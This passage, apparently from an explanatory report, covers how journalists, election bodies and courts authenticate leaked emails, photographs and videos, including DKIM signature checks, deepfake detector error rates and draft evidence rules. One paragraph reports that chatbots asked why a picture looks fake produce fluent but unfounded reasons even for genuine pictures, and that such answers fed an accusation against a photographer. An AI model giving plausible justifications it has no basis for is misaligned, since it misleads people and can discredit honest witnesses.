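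3. A forger can write false headers, so they looked for anachronisms, such as a type of check that didn't exist on the supposed date. They found none, and in spot checks the headers matched each provider's format at the time.
4. They compared the contents with public information and interviewed people involved.
5. Four independent experts reviewed the methods.

Roush (2025), in *How Bloomberg reported on the Epstein emails*, quotes the reporters' reasoning that it would be hard to forge so many emails, spanning two decades, with such consistent details. The reporters found no meaningful evidence of fakery. They did find that somebody had deleted some emails, according to Bloomberg News (2025). DKIM signatures cover each message separately, so they can't show that one is missing.

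| Leak | Emails tested | Valid signature | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podesta | Nearly 23,000 | About 25% | 25% failed, 50% had nothing to check |
| Macron | 71,848 | 29% | Posted without verification |
| Hunter Biden drive | Nearly 129,000 | 17% | Inconclusive |
| Epstein, 2013–2022 | Not given for these years | About 45% | Supported by headers and outside sources |

These percentages depend mostly on which providers people used and when, and on who handled the files afterwards, so they don't measure how much of each leak is genuine.

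### The emails that nobody can verify

Forged emails will almost always be in the unverified part of a leak. As with unsigned photographs, verifying the rest can make that part less credible. Suppose a hacker steals 10,000 emails, 100 of them embarrassing, and adds 50 embarrassing forgeries. Before any check, an embarrassing email has a 67% chance of being genuine. If half of the genuine emails carry valid signatures, 50 of the embarrassing ones are almost certainly real. The other 100 include 50 forgeries, so each has only a 50% chance of being genuine.

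Investigators can sometimes check an unsigned email against a signed reply, because the text quoted in the reply shows what the replier's copy said. Many checks on old mail fail because providers replace their keys from time to time and overwrite the old public ones, but investigators may be able to recover the missing key.

ZK Email's *The DKIM Public Key Archive* (2024) describes a project that has collected about a million public keys, partly by spending $360 to search the records of a million websites. The project can also work out some lost keys from old emails. With the usual type of signature, a public key consists of a very large number, n, and a smaller one, e. If s is the signature and m is the number that the server signed, then s^e − m is a multiple of n. Two emails signed with the same key give two multiples of n, and their greatest common divisor is n or n times a small number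 that is easy to remove. The archive recovered many old Gmail keys this way.

A key recovered only from the disputed emails would prove nothing, because a forger could have signed those emails with their own key. The key has to be recovered from emails in other people's mailboxes. Users must also trust the archive to have recorded its keys correctly, as ZK Email admits.

### The proposal to publish old keys

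Green wants to eliminate this kind of proof. In 2020 he asked Google to replace its signing keys every few weeks and publish the old private ones. Anyone could then forge an old email with a valid signature, so a signature would no longer prove that a stolen email was genuine. He suggested starting with the key that Google had used from 2012 to 2016.

His argument is about privacy. A signature has to convince the receiving server, which normally gets the email within minutes or hours. Keeping it valid for years mainly helps people who steal email to publish it, sell it or blackmail its owner. Providers never asked their customers whether they wanted this, and anyone who wants lasting proof can sign a message with other software. The number of possible victims is huge; Specter and colleagues note that a 2013 breach compromised all three billion Yahoo accounts.

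*KeyForge* is a more careful version of the same idea. To avoid publishing a separate old key for every short period, it arranges keys in a tree, so that anyone with one key from higher up can derive all the keys below it. Signatures "expire" after a set delay, long enough for delivery. In tests, KeyForge signed faster than DKIM with its common 2048-bit keys and used 42% less bandwidth per message.

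A thief who stays inside an account could still publish each email before its signature expires. An enhanced version deals with this by letting whoever controls an account request forged emails addressed to that account. The thief could then prove they had access to the account, but not that any particular email was real. Because the enhanced version adds overhead, Specter and colleagues recommend the simpler one for most uses.

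Readers of Green's post objected that the public needs to know whether an email came from a politician's account. One wrote that the plan would provide "a hiding place for scoundrels" and that there was no evidence that DKIM had increased the theft of email. Another feared that forgeries with valid signatures could frighten a victim or fool people who didn't know the key was public. DKIM's inventors also seem to disagree. Jon Callas, one of its original authors, has called the lasting proof a design flaw, according to Specter and colleagues. A commenter who also claimed to be an author of DKIM called it "a nice accident" that helps companies investigate misconduct by employees.

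Green's supporters answer that police with a warrant can testify to where they got an email, so they don't need the signature. That argument is good for courts but weak for journalists, whose source may be anonymous or a criminal. Specter and colleagues accept that reporters could still confirm selected emails by careful investigation, as they did with handwritten letters. But the Post could get outside confirmation for only some of the emails on Hunter Biden's drive, and it relied heavily on signatures to verify emails there.

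Publishing the keys would let every sender of an old email cast doubt on it, whereas someone who plants fakes has to create that doubt one leak at a time. A politician could truthfully say that anybody might have forged the email. Brazile's denial failed because the signature was still good in October 2016. If Google had published the key within weeks of the email, no one could have disproved her denial without other evidence.

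Some leaks could still be verified under the proposal. The last Macron emails dated from eleven days before the leak, so if Google had waited three weeks to publish each key, anyone could have verified the emails from the last days of the theft. Recipients of a leak could also register a dated hash of the files with a public timestamping service, to prove later that they had the emails before the key was published. Green thinks these exceptions matter little, because most thieves copy years of old mail at once.

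Each internet domain has its own keys, so a government department could keep its old private keys secret even if Google published the old ones for Gmail. But this wouldn't protect political figures who use Gmail, because Google signs their mail with the same key as everyone else's. Podesta's emails came from a Google account, as did most of the material in the Macron leak.

Ordinary people may gain less privacy than Green hopes. A blackmailer's victim already knows the emails are real, and the victim's family is unlikely to check a signature. Proof matters more to strangers, such as editors and buyers of stolen data. The case for keeping the signatures therefore looks stronger for leaks about powerful people than for leaks about the far larger number of users whom newspapers will never cover.

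Some people who run their own mail servers have published their old private keys. The owner of nicholasjohnson.ch (2023) has done so, while conceding that the practice could make valuable leaks from companies and governments less credible. diziet (2023), in *DKIM*, released a free tool that automates it. *DKIM2 Best Practices* (Herr, 2026), draft guidance for DKIM's successor, recommends replacing keys regularly. Replacing keys alone won't make old emails deniable, because projects like ZK Email's save the public keys.

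### Recordings without a signature

Unlike an email, a phone video can't be authenticated through a mail server, so investigators compare it with things its maker couldn't control. Erfan Kouchari's disputed photographs of the 1 March 2026 strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran show what each comparison can contribute.

The first step is to get the original file, which Kouchari published. An original file usually records the camera and the time, but those details are easier to fake than a run of frames taken just before and after the disputed one.

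Pictures of the same scene taken from another angle help if they come from an independent photographer. Investigators can check whether the same people and wreckage appear in both sets, in places that fit the two viewpoints. They also have to establish that the two photographers weren't working from the same source, because image generators can produce matching pictures.

To confirm where a disputed image was taken, investigators compare its buildings, trees and street furniture with satellite images and older photographs of the same place. A forger can easily copy a landmark but is less likely to get the spacing of the windows on a side street right.

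Investigators can use shadows to check a picture's claimed date. On 1 March the midday sun in Tehran is about 47 degrees above the horizon, so a five-metre lamp post on level ground can't cast a shadow shorter than about 4.7 metres. At midday on 1 June its shadow would be about 1.2 metres long, so a picture with a shadow that short must be from another time of year than 1 March. This check can't distinguish 1 March from mid-October, when the midday sun is equally high, and it doesn't work under cloud or smoke.

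Finally, investigators look for witnesses, hospital records and other reports of a strike at that time. These matter most when the picture is real but the caption may be false, as with the footage of a Kharkiv explosion that dated from 2017.

Showing that a picture is fake can be much quicker than showing that it is genuine, because one impossible detail is enough. BBC Verify flagged the picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran within hours. A genuine picture has to pass every check, and some checks depend on finding a witness. The Washington Post took 17 days from Jaime Phillips's first email to trace her to Project Veritas, even though it had her phone number from the start.

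Newsrooms without forensic staff can turn to WITNESS, whose rapid response force puts fact-checkers in touch with specialists in AI-generated media. Specialists can't always settle a case, as with the video of the Borhan Street strike. Investigators could still establish that the strike was real without deciding whether the video was genuine.

### Detectors that call genuine pictures fake

Many people skip these comparisons and use detection software instead. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) tested how often that goes wrong. Ali ran three freely available detectors on 2,000 genuine photographs from Flickr and 2,000 pictures made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 in April 2026. A smaller test of 400 of the same pictures added a commercial detector from Hive and OpenAI's own watermark check.

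| Detector | Genuine pictures wrongly flagged | AI pictures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned SigLIP2 (free) | 16.8% | 85.0% |
| SigLIP2 and DINOv2 combined (free) | 5.5% | 79.1% |
| Community Forensics (free) | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Hive (commercial) | 0 of 200 | 84.0% |
| OpenAI's watermark check | 0 of 200 | 18.0% |

The watermark check missed most of the AI pictures partly because OpenAI began adding the mark only around 25 April, after many of the pictures had appeared.

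A detector that catches 85% of fakes can still flag more genuine pictures than fakes when most pictures are genuine. In a set of 1,000 pictures, 50 of them fake, the detector would flag about 43 fakes and 160 genuine pictures, so a flagged picture would have a 79% chance of being real. Hive flagged none of the 200 genuine pictures it was tested on, but with so small a sample, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 1.8%. In that case, 29% of the pictures it flagged in this example would be real.

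Anybody who wants to discredit a photograph can also try several detectors and publish the worst result. For 20.7% of the genuine pictures, at least one of the three free detectors gave a false alarm. If errors on different pictures are independent, someone who runs ten genuine photographs of one event through all three has about a 90% chance of getting at least one false alarm. The accuser then needs no skill to take a screenshot of it and present it as proof that the photographer is a forger.

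Honest checkers can reduce the errors by requiring more than one detector to flag a picture. Only 33 of the 2,000 genuine pictures, or 1.7%, set off two of the three free detectors, and none set off all three. Requiring two detectors still caught 69.5% of the AI pictures, while requiring all three caught only 6.5%. The two-detector rule lowers the chance of a false alarm among ten genuine photographs from 90% to about 15%.

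A chatbot's opinion is weaker evidence than a detector's score unless the chatbot has run a test, such as reading a watermark. If someone asks a chatbot why a picture looks fake, it can give a fluent list of reasons even when the picture is genuine. The accusation against Kouchari relied partly on such answers.

Ali's error rates may understate the errors on wartime footage. The photographs came from Flickr and date from 2004 to 2014, while a witness's clip has often passed through several messaging apps before anyone runs a detector on it.

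## Election authorities, governments and courts

Checking disputed material can take weeks, and the people who most need the result often have to act sooner. French voters went to the polls less than two days after the Macron leak came out, too soon for anyone to separate the genuine files from the forged ones. France's electoral commission tried to keep the contents out of the news until the vote was over.

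### The French request to the media

France sets up this temporary commission two months before a presidential election to ensure that candidates get equal treatment and public services stay neutral. Macron's staff alerted the commission and the broadcasting regulator on the Friday night. At 11:30 p.m. the regulator emailed radio and television correspondents, asking them not to pass on election news from online platforms. The next day the commission asked all media not to report the contents of the files, especially on their websites, and reminded them that spreading false information can be a crime. According to Jeangène Vilmer, it had also referred the leak to the Paris prosecutor within hours.

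The commission depended on voluntary cooperation. The law bans distributing election propaganda electronically during the blackout before the vote, but a news article about a leak isn't clearly propaganda, so the law alone might not have kept the files out of the papers. It did stop the candidates from responding to anything the papers published.

*Le Monde* gave this as a reason for waiting. In a short article on the Saturday, it argued that whoever had released the documents so late, when candidates and their supporters couldn't speak, clearly meant to disrupt the election. It promised to publish any revelations after investigating them under its own rules, without letting anonymous people manipulate it. Most traditional outlets waited too. Afterwards several of them used the files to describe how Macron had raised almost €13 million in record time without public money or an established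 party, and nobody found anything illegal.

David Martinon, France's ambassador for cyberdiplomacy, called the commission's request crucial to limiting the damage. It probably kept the leak off television, but polls had consistently put Macron 20 to 25 points ahead, and Jeangène Vilmer thinks Macron would probably have won even if France had responded less well. Such a request also works only where voters get their news from traditional media. In a French survey that Jeangène Vilmer cites, 75% of people trusted news from traditional media, compared with 25% for social networks. By 2019 he thought the yellow vest protests had shown that alternative outlets were gaining ground.

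The commission's independence helped as well. In 2016 the Obama administration held back over the hacking of the Democrats partly because it didn't want to seem to favour Hillary Clinton. A French minister who asked for silence in 2017 would have been suspected of favouring Macron, who had belonged to the government until the previous summer.

The strongest objection to such requests is that they can keep genuine revelations from voters. The commission acted before anyone had gone through the files, so its request would have applied to a real scandal too. Just before the blackout, Macron's campaign told voters that the archive contained many fakes, but most newspapers would not tell them which documents were real. The real ones included the email about laying off as many employees as possible after the election. Publishing the truth a week later, as *Le Monde* promised to do, doesn't help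 people who have already voted. A candidate could even make a request for silence more likely by filling the campaign's own mailboxes with decoys, because false documents are a good reason to make one.

The commission would have done less harm by asking the media to hold back only what they hadn't authenticated. Reporters could then have checked email signatures on the Saturday morning and published any newsworthy email that passed.

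Canada adapted the French model in 2019. Karina Gould, the minister of democratic institutions, said that her plan drew on France's Council of State, which housed the commission. In the Canadian version, a panel of five senior civil servants tells the public during a campaign if interference threatens a free and fair election. Because the panel informs voters rather than asking the media for silence, it is less likely than the French commission to bury a genuine leak. It made no announcement in the 2019 or 2021 election. In 2021 officials saw signs of a campaign on the Chinese platform WeChat against a Conservative candidate, but the panel decided that this fell short of its threshold. A high threshold protects the panel from looking partisan, but it also means that neither election showed whether an announcement would work.

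### Exposing Soviet forgeries

A government can also tell the public who made a fake. The US State Department set up the Active Measures Working Group for this purpose in 1981, with officials from the CIA, the FBI, the Pentagon and the US Information Agency. "Active measures" was the Soviet term for covert influence, including forgery. Fletcher Schoen and Christopher Lamb tell the group's history in *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (2012), a study for the National Defense University. Embassies sent in suspicious documents, specialists examined them, and the group published its findings. Its first chairman, Dennis Kux, avoided cases that the group couldn't prove in public, to protect its credibility.

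Before the 1984 Los Angeles Olympics, African and Asian Olympic committees received letters, supposedly from the Ku Klux Klan, threatening their athletes. That August, the US attorney general publicly attributed the letters to the KGB. No team is known to have stayed away because of them.

The group's best-known success concerned AIDS. From 1985 Soviet media spread the story that American military scientists had created the virus. The group described the campaign in a 1987 report, and that October Mikhail Gorbachev complained about the report to the secretary of state, George Shultz. Soviet scientists disowned the story soon afterwards. Schoen and Lamb credit the group with making disinformation more damaging to Moscow itself. But American health officials had also put cooperation on AIDS research in doubt, and Gorbachev was about to sign a missile treaty and wanted good relations with the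 United States. The report clearly hurt, since Gorbachev complained about it, but it might not have been enough without these other pressures.

These forgeries worked only if people believed them, so exposing them was effective. But exposure also made it easier to dismiss genuine evidence from Moscow, such as the Trawniki card, as another KGB forgery.

### The warning of February 2022

On 3 February 2022, three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the US government tried to pre-empt a possible fake. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said Russia might produce a graphic propaganda video, with corpses and actors playing mourners, to create a pretext for war. When a reporter asked the State Department for evidence, its spokesman, Ned Price, offered only the government's own statement. The plan is therefore an allegation, though later events made it more credible.

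No video on that scale appeared, but smaller staged ones did. On 18 February the separatist leaders in Donetsk and Luhansk published urgent appeals to evacuate, but metadata showed they had recorded them two days earlier. On 22 February pro-Russian media showed bodies in a vehicle that a Ukrainian roadside bomb had supposedly hit. Experts told Bellingcat, an open-source investigative group, that a cut in one skull resembled those made in an autopsy.

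The warning didn't prevent the invasion. It may have deterred the large video, but Russia may never have firmly planned one, or may have dropped it for other reasons. The warning probably prepared journalists to look for staging, which would partly explain how quickly they examined the metadata, but this is uncertain because Bellingcat and others had been checking footage from the Donbas for years.

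### Warnings that discredit genuine evidence

In experiments by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, general warnings about deepfakes made people more suspicious of real videos as well as fake ones. But the warning of February 2022 specified the fake's maker, subject and purpose, so it gave people little reason to doubt footage of, say, a Russian tank column.

The warning did give viewers reason to doubt any video of Ukrainians killing civilians in the Donbas. Suppose they thought such a video was equally likely to be genuine or fake, and the warning tripled their odds that it was fake. They would then put the chance that it was genuine at 25%. That would be sensible if the warning was right, but victims of a real Ukrainian atrocity that week would have struggled to convince anyone. Nobody appears to have measured the size of this effect.

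A dishonest government can issue the same kind of warning to protect itself or an ally. On 13 March 2018 Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, said rebels near Damascus were preparing to stage a chemical attack and blame it on the Syrian government, which Russia supported. On 7 April chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, in the same area. Russia said the attack was staged, but in 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the gas cylinders. Gerasimov had already given the explanation that Russia would use, so nobody had to plant a fake. It has not been proven that he knew an attack was coming.

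To the public, Kirby's and Gerasimov's warnings looked alike, because both came from a military official who had a stake in the conflict and published no evidence. Governments that want people to tell such warnings apart have to publish something outsiders can check, as the Active Measures Working Group did, even if this reveals a little about their sources.

Honest warnings can also be wrong. In October 2020, five days after the New York Post published emails from Hunter Biden's laptop, 51 former intelligence officials wrote that the story looked like a Russian information operation, though they said they had no evidence of Russian involvement. Many people were expecting a repeat of the 2016 leaks, and Twitter had blocked links to the Post's story for about two days. Experts later verified many of the emails, and nobody has shown that Russia was involved. The officials had planted nothing,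 and people doubted the genuine emails because they were expecting a fake.

### How courts authenticate a recording

Courts can take longer than voters to examine evidence, and they can compel people to hand over original files. Even so, American federal courts require little proof to admit a recording. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. Testimony from a witness who was there and recognises the scene is usually enough. The other side can then challenge the recording before the jury decides whether it is genuine.

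This system assumes that people can tell real recordings from synthetic ones well enough for it to work. In the abstract of a forthcoming article, Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University call that an unstated premise (Legal Theory Blog, *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026). Witnesses can be fooled as well as juries, because a person who remembers an event can sincerely vouch for a good fake recording of it.

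### Lawyers who suggested that genuine recordings were fake

Defendants used similar arguments before deepfakes existed. Ali compares the liar's dividend to the "Trojan horse" defence, in which the accused blames malicious software for what is on a computer, and to the older claim that someone else did it.

Tesla's lawyers cited deepfakes to cast doubt on a genuine interview in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in California in 2018 while its Autopilot system was on. His family's lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk about the 2016 interview, in which he said that Tesla's cars could already drive themselves more safely than a person could. The company wouldn't confirm that the statement was authentic, and argued that Musk, like many public figures, was a target of deepfakes. The interview had taken place in front of an audience and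 had been online for nearly seven years. In April 2023 the judge, Evette Pennypacker, called the argument deeply troubling, because accepting it would let famous people say anything in public and avoid responsibility for it. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions for up to three hours. Tesla settled the case a year later.

Lawyers for Guy Reffitt and Joshua Doolin, who were tried over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, also suggested that video evidence might be AI-made or manipulated. The courts convicted both men. In Reffitt's case, prosecutors also had his messages and the testimony of his son, who had secretly recorded him talking about the attack, so a claim that one clip was fake couldn't explain all the evidence.

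These failures are encouraging, but other evidence strongly supported each recording. They don't show how the same claim would fare against a lone video from an unknown witness. Successful claims would also attract less attention if a party quietly withdrew the recording or settled.

Judges already have some power to stop lawyers from spreading general doubt. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, gives two examples. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court agreed that a defendant should not be allowed to show the jury how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to his own case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defence won, and the court then overturned the judgment. A baseless claim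 can therefore delay the other side's case considerably, even when a judge eventually punishes it.

### Fabrications that reached a court

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, the plaintiffs submitted a video that supposedly showed a witness supporting their case. The judge, Victoria Kolakowski, noticed that the woman's face was fuzzy, her voice was flat and disjointed, and she kept repeating the same expressions. The real woman also appeared in an authentic exhibit, which made the difference easier to see. In September 2025 Kolakowski concluded that the video was a deepfake and dismissed the case for good.

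The plaintiffs wanted the judge to believe the video, so it was an ordinary forgery rather than a planted fake. It was also crude, and judges may not be able to spot better fakes by eye. But the punishment is relevant to planted fakes too, because a party caught submitting one can lose the whole case, a far greater loss than most of the online operators in earlier cases faced. That threat doesn't deter someone who plants a fake online and is never a party to the case.

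In Texas, a confidential informant gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later had the charges dismissed without explaining why in the court record. The fabrication was revealed in open court in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, points out that nobody has established whether the informant used AI, and that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination caught the fake.

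The rule-makers learned of the Texas case from a survey. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, asked federal trial and bankruptcy judges whether anyone had challenged a recording or photograph in their cases as a deepfake. About 45% of them replied, and only 15 of those 931 judges said yes, according to the May agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Ten had seen one challenge in two years, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28 challenges.

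Researchers could trace four of the cases that these judges named, and none contained a ruling on whether a recording was a deepfake:

- In one, the expert's report arrived too late for the court to consider it.
- In another, the parties were arguing about a zoomed-in clip.
- In a third, the court record showed no dispute at all.
- The fourth was the Texas informant's.

The survey suggests that alleged deepfakes were rare in federal courts up to the end of 2025, but its figures can't include fakes that nobody questioned. It also didn't cover state courts, which hear most family disputes. Brinsa cites a Virginia judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

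### The draft American rule

The committee has spent about three years on AI evidence. Its working draft, Rule 901(c), would make a lawyer who calls something an AI fake give the judge a reason first:

| | Who must act | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Present rule | Party offering the recording | Enough for a reasonable jury to find it genuine |
| Draft rule, first step | Party calling it an AI fake | Enough for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated all or part of it |
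| Draft rule, second step | Party offering the recording | That it is more likely than not genuine |

If the challenger fails at the first step, the present rule still applies. The second step is harder to meet than the present rule for the party offering the recording. Under the present rule, a judge who thinks there is a 30% chance that a recording is genuine might have to let the jury see it, because a reasonable jury could disagree. Under the second step, the judge would have to exclude it. Challengers would normally have to give notice before the trial, so that the other side had time to respond.

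The first step would stop an unsupported claim like the one in the Tesla case. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes from the survey that such claims already fail in most federal courtrooms. According to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, the committee had also noted that courts ask for some proof from anyone who alleges that hackers tampered with evidence.

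But a planted fake could help a challenger get past the first step. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, has suggested listing facts that could support a challenge. Brinsa reports that the list includes missing metadata, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held the recording, and independent evidence that contradicts it. A bystander's genuine clip that has passed through messaging apps may already have the first three problems. Someone who wants to discredit it could supply the fourth by planting a fake that shows the same event happening differently.

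The bystander would then have difficulty at the second step. According to the committee's draft note, a witness's word will not ordinarily be enough there, because the witness may be fooled by a good fake. That reason is sound when someone else supplied the disputed file, but much weaker when the witness filmed the event and still has the phone. Judges would need to treat the two situations differently, and the word "ordinarily" in the draft leaves them room to do so.

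Detection software could also supply the challenger's first piece of evidence, but false alarms would remain a problem even if two tools had to agree. In Ali's smaller test, that rule caught 91.5% of the AI pictures and wrongly flagged about 2% of the genuine ones. If parties tested 1,000 exhibits of which 10 were fake, the rule would flag about 9 fakes and 20 genuine exhibits, so a flagged exhibit would have only a 32% chance of being fake. Judges could save time and make the results more reliable by allowing testing only where there was already a specific reason for suspicion. If half of the exhibits tested were then fake, a flagged exhibit would have a 98% chance of being fake.

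In May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead for now because few courts had faced the problem, but it plans to keep a finished draft ready in case that changes. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) also notes how few cases there have been so far. On 15 October the committee heard from a panel of experts in Boston. Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI, said she didn't believe science would ever provide a way to detect AI images, and Devin Norder of Meta said that people can't tell the output of recent models from authentic material. Both speakers work on labelling AI content, so they know the subject well, but their companies also have an interest in people relying on labels.

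The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, had earlier called a year's delay reasonable if it meant getting the rule right. The delay may last longer. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project because of the burden on lawyers, the pace of the technology and disagreement about how to define AI. By contrast, Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported in early November that the province's Civil Rules Committee was drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text that month.

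### Doubt before the International Criminal Court

An American challenger would have to produce evidence at the first step, but that may be too much to ask of a defendant before the International Criminal Court. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the court, forbids it from requiring an accused person to disprove anything. Dashti proposes a lower threshold for "synthetic doubt", his term for an objection that a digital item may be AI-made, and he thinks this threshold is compatible with the statute.

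Such an objection can cause delay. Suppose prosecutors rely on 200 videos and one specialist needs two days to authenticate each. If the defence could demand a full examination of every video just by saying that deepfakes exist, the work would take 400 days, or more than a year and a half. If the court required a specific reason and only ten objections gave one, it would take 20 days. Dashti doesn't measure the delay, and no chamber of the court has yet ruled on a fully developed objection of this kind.

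His procedure has three steps:

1. The party offering the recording explains where it came from and how investigators preserved it. A video that matters little needs less explanation than one that supposedly captures an order to kill.
2. The objector gives a concrete reason to doubt this particular item, such as two versions that don't match, an unexplained edit, or a documented detector alert about one face or one stretch of audio. "Videos can be deepfaked" is not enough, and neither is a screenshot of a detector's score or the lack of Content Credentials.
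3. The judges choose a proportionate response. They can order the other side to hand over files, hear an expert, give the recording less weight or, exceptionally, exclude it.

The objector has to explain the doubt but doesn't have to prove that anything is fake. Dashti compares this to the court's existing rule that the defence must give notice of an alibi, which doesn't oblige the accused to prove it. If an objection fails, the defence can still challenge the recording in other ways. If prosecutors hold the original file and the defence can't examine it, he would lower the threshold or have the judges order disclosure first. Otherwise the prosecution could defeat objections by withholding the material the defence needs to make them.

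Dashti applies the procedure to Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander for whom the court issued an arrest warrant in 2017, relying partly on social media videos of executions. Al-Werfalli died in 2021 without standing trial, so no defence lawyer tested the videos. Under the procedure, the lack of signed records for footage from 2017 would count neither for nor against it. Investigators would have to show who first posted each video, match the location and time to other evidence, and prove that nobody had altered their copy. That last proof covers the file only from the moment they collect it, so it can't rule out an earlier fake. The eyeWitness app, used in the Congolese case, partly closes this gap by hashing footage at the moment of filming.

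One reason Dashti would accept at the second step is evidence that the same source has spread manipulated material before. This is sensible when the source did so, but a militia that had falsely attributed a fake to a human rights group could cite it against every genuine video the group submits. Judges could ask for proof of who made the earlier fake before counting it against the source, but nobody may be able to provide it after operations like the Russian fake fact-checks of 2022, whose makers remain unidentified.
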